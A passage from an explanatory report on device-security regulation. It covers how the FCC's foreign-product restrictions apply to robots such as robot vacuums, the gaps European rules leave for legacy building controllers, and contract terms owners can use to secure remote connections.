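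The definition covers more than humanoids. It includes networked ground robots that weigh over 4.4 pounds (2 kg) with their docking station, sense their surroundings and have software to control their movement or collect data. *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners* (Schenck, 2026) reports that the FCC has confirmed robot vacuums count. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports that warehouse vehicles may count too, even if they follow fixed paths.

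Whether a robot is covered depends mainly on where it comes from rather than how secure it is. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that even an American company's robot is generally covered if the company builds it abroad. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption. Officials consider the product's security risks when reviewing the application, but the manufacturer must also commit to a plan for production in the United States.

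Under the FCC's rules, the restriction would have blocked changes to robots already authorised, including software updates that fix security flaws. The FCC (2026) issued a waiver that lets manufacturers keep sending software updates. Hardware changes are more difficult, and Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reports that the agency first allowed one for an existing robot in October.

Foreign-made consumer routers, drones and certain power inverters are also on the list, but its categories don't include TV boxes, home hubs or building controllers. A separate rule that took effect on 13 October bars some new products with components from listed companies such as Huawei, so it may affect a few of these devices.

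### Equipment the rules leave out

The largest gap is equipment that people already own. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the main European requirements apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies them later. Reporting requirements also apply to older products, but manufacturers don't have to search them for flaws.

The gap will last for decades in building equipment. If controllers last 25 years and owners replace a steady 4% of them each year, 60% of the controllers in use in Europe would still be older than the rules in December 2037, ten years after the main requirements begin. In the United States, neither the voluntary label nor the list of restricted products covers ordinary building controllers, so new ones may be no more secure than those they replace.

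Product laws also contain few rules about how an owner connects a device. Even if a manufacturer supplies a secure controller, an installer can attach a mobile modem to it and forget the modem is there. Some owners, such as hospitals and data centres under the EU's NIS2 directive, have separate security duties, but many ordinary offices don't.

Owners can fill part of this gap through contracts. A maintenance contract can require the contractor to list every remote connection, remove temporary modems and give the owner a backup of each controller's settings. A lease can state whether the landlord or the tenant is responsible for updates. Green also recommends listing the software components in the BMS server's operator interface and ranking them by risk, which would help an owner decide what to replace first. Marek and colleagues warn that manufacturers increasingly sell cloud-based products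 that need remote access to work properly, so an owner who wants to keep a building isolated should check before buying whether new equipment will work without a remote connection.
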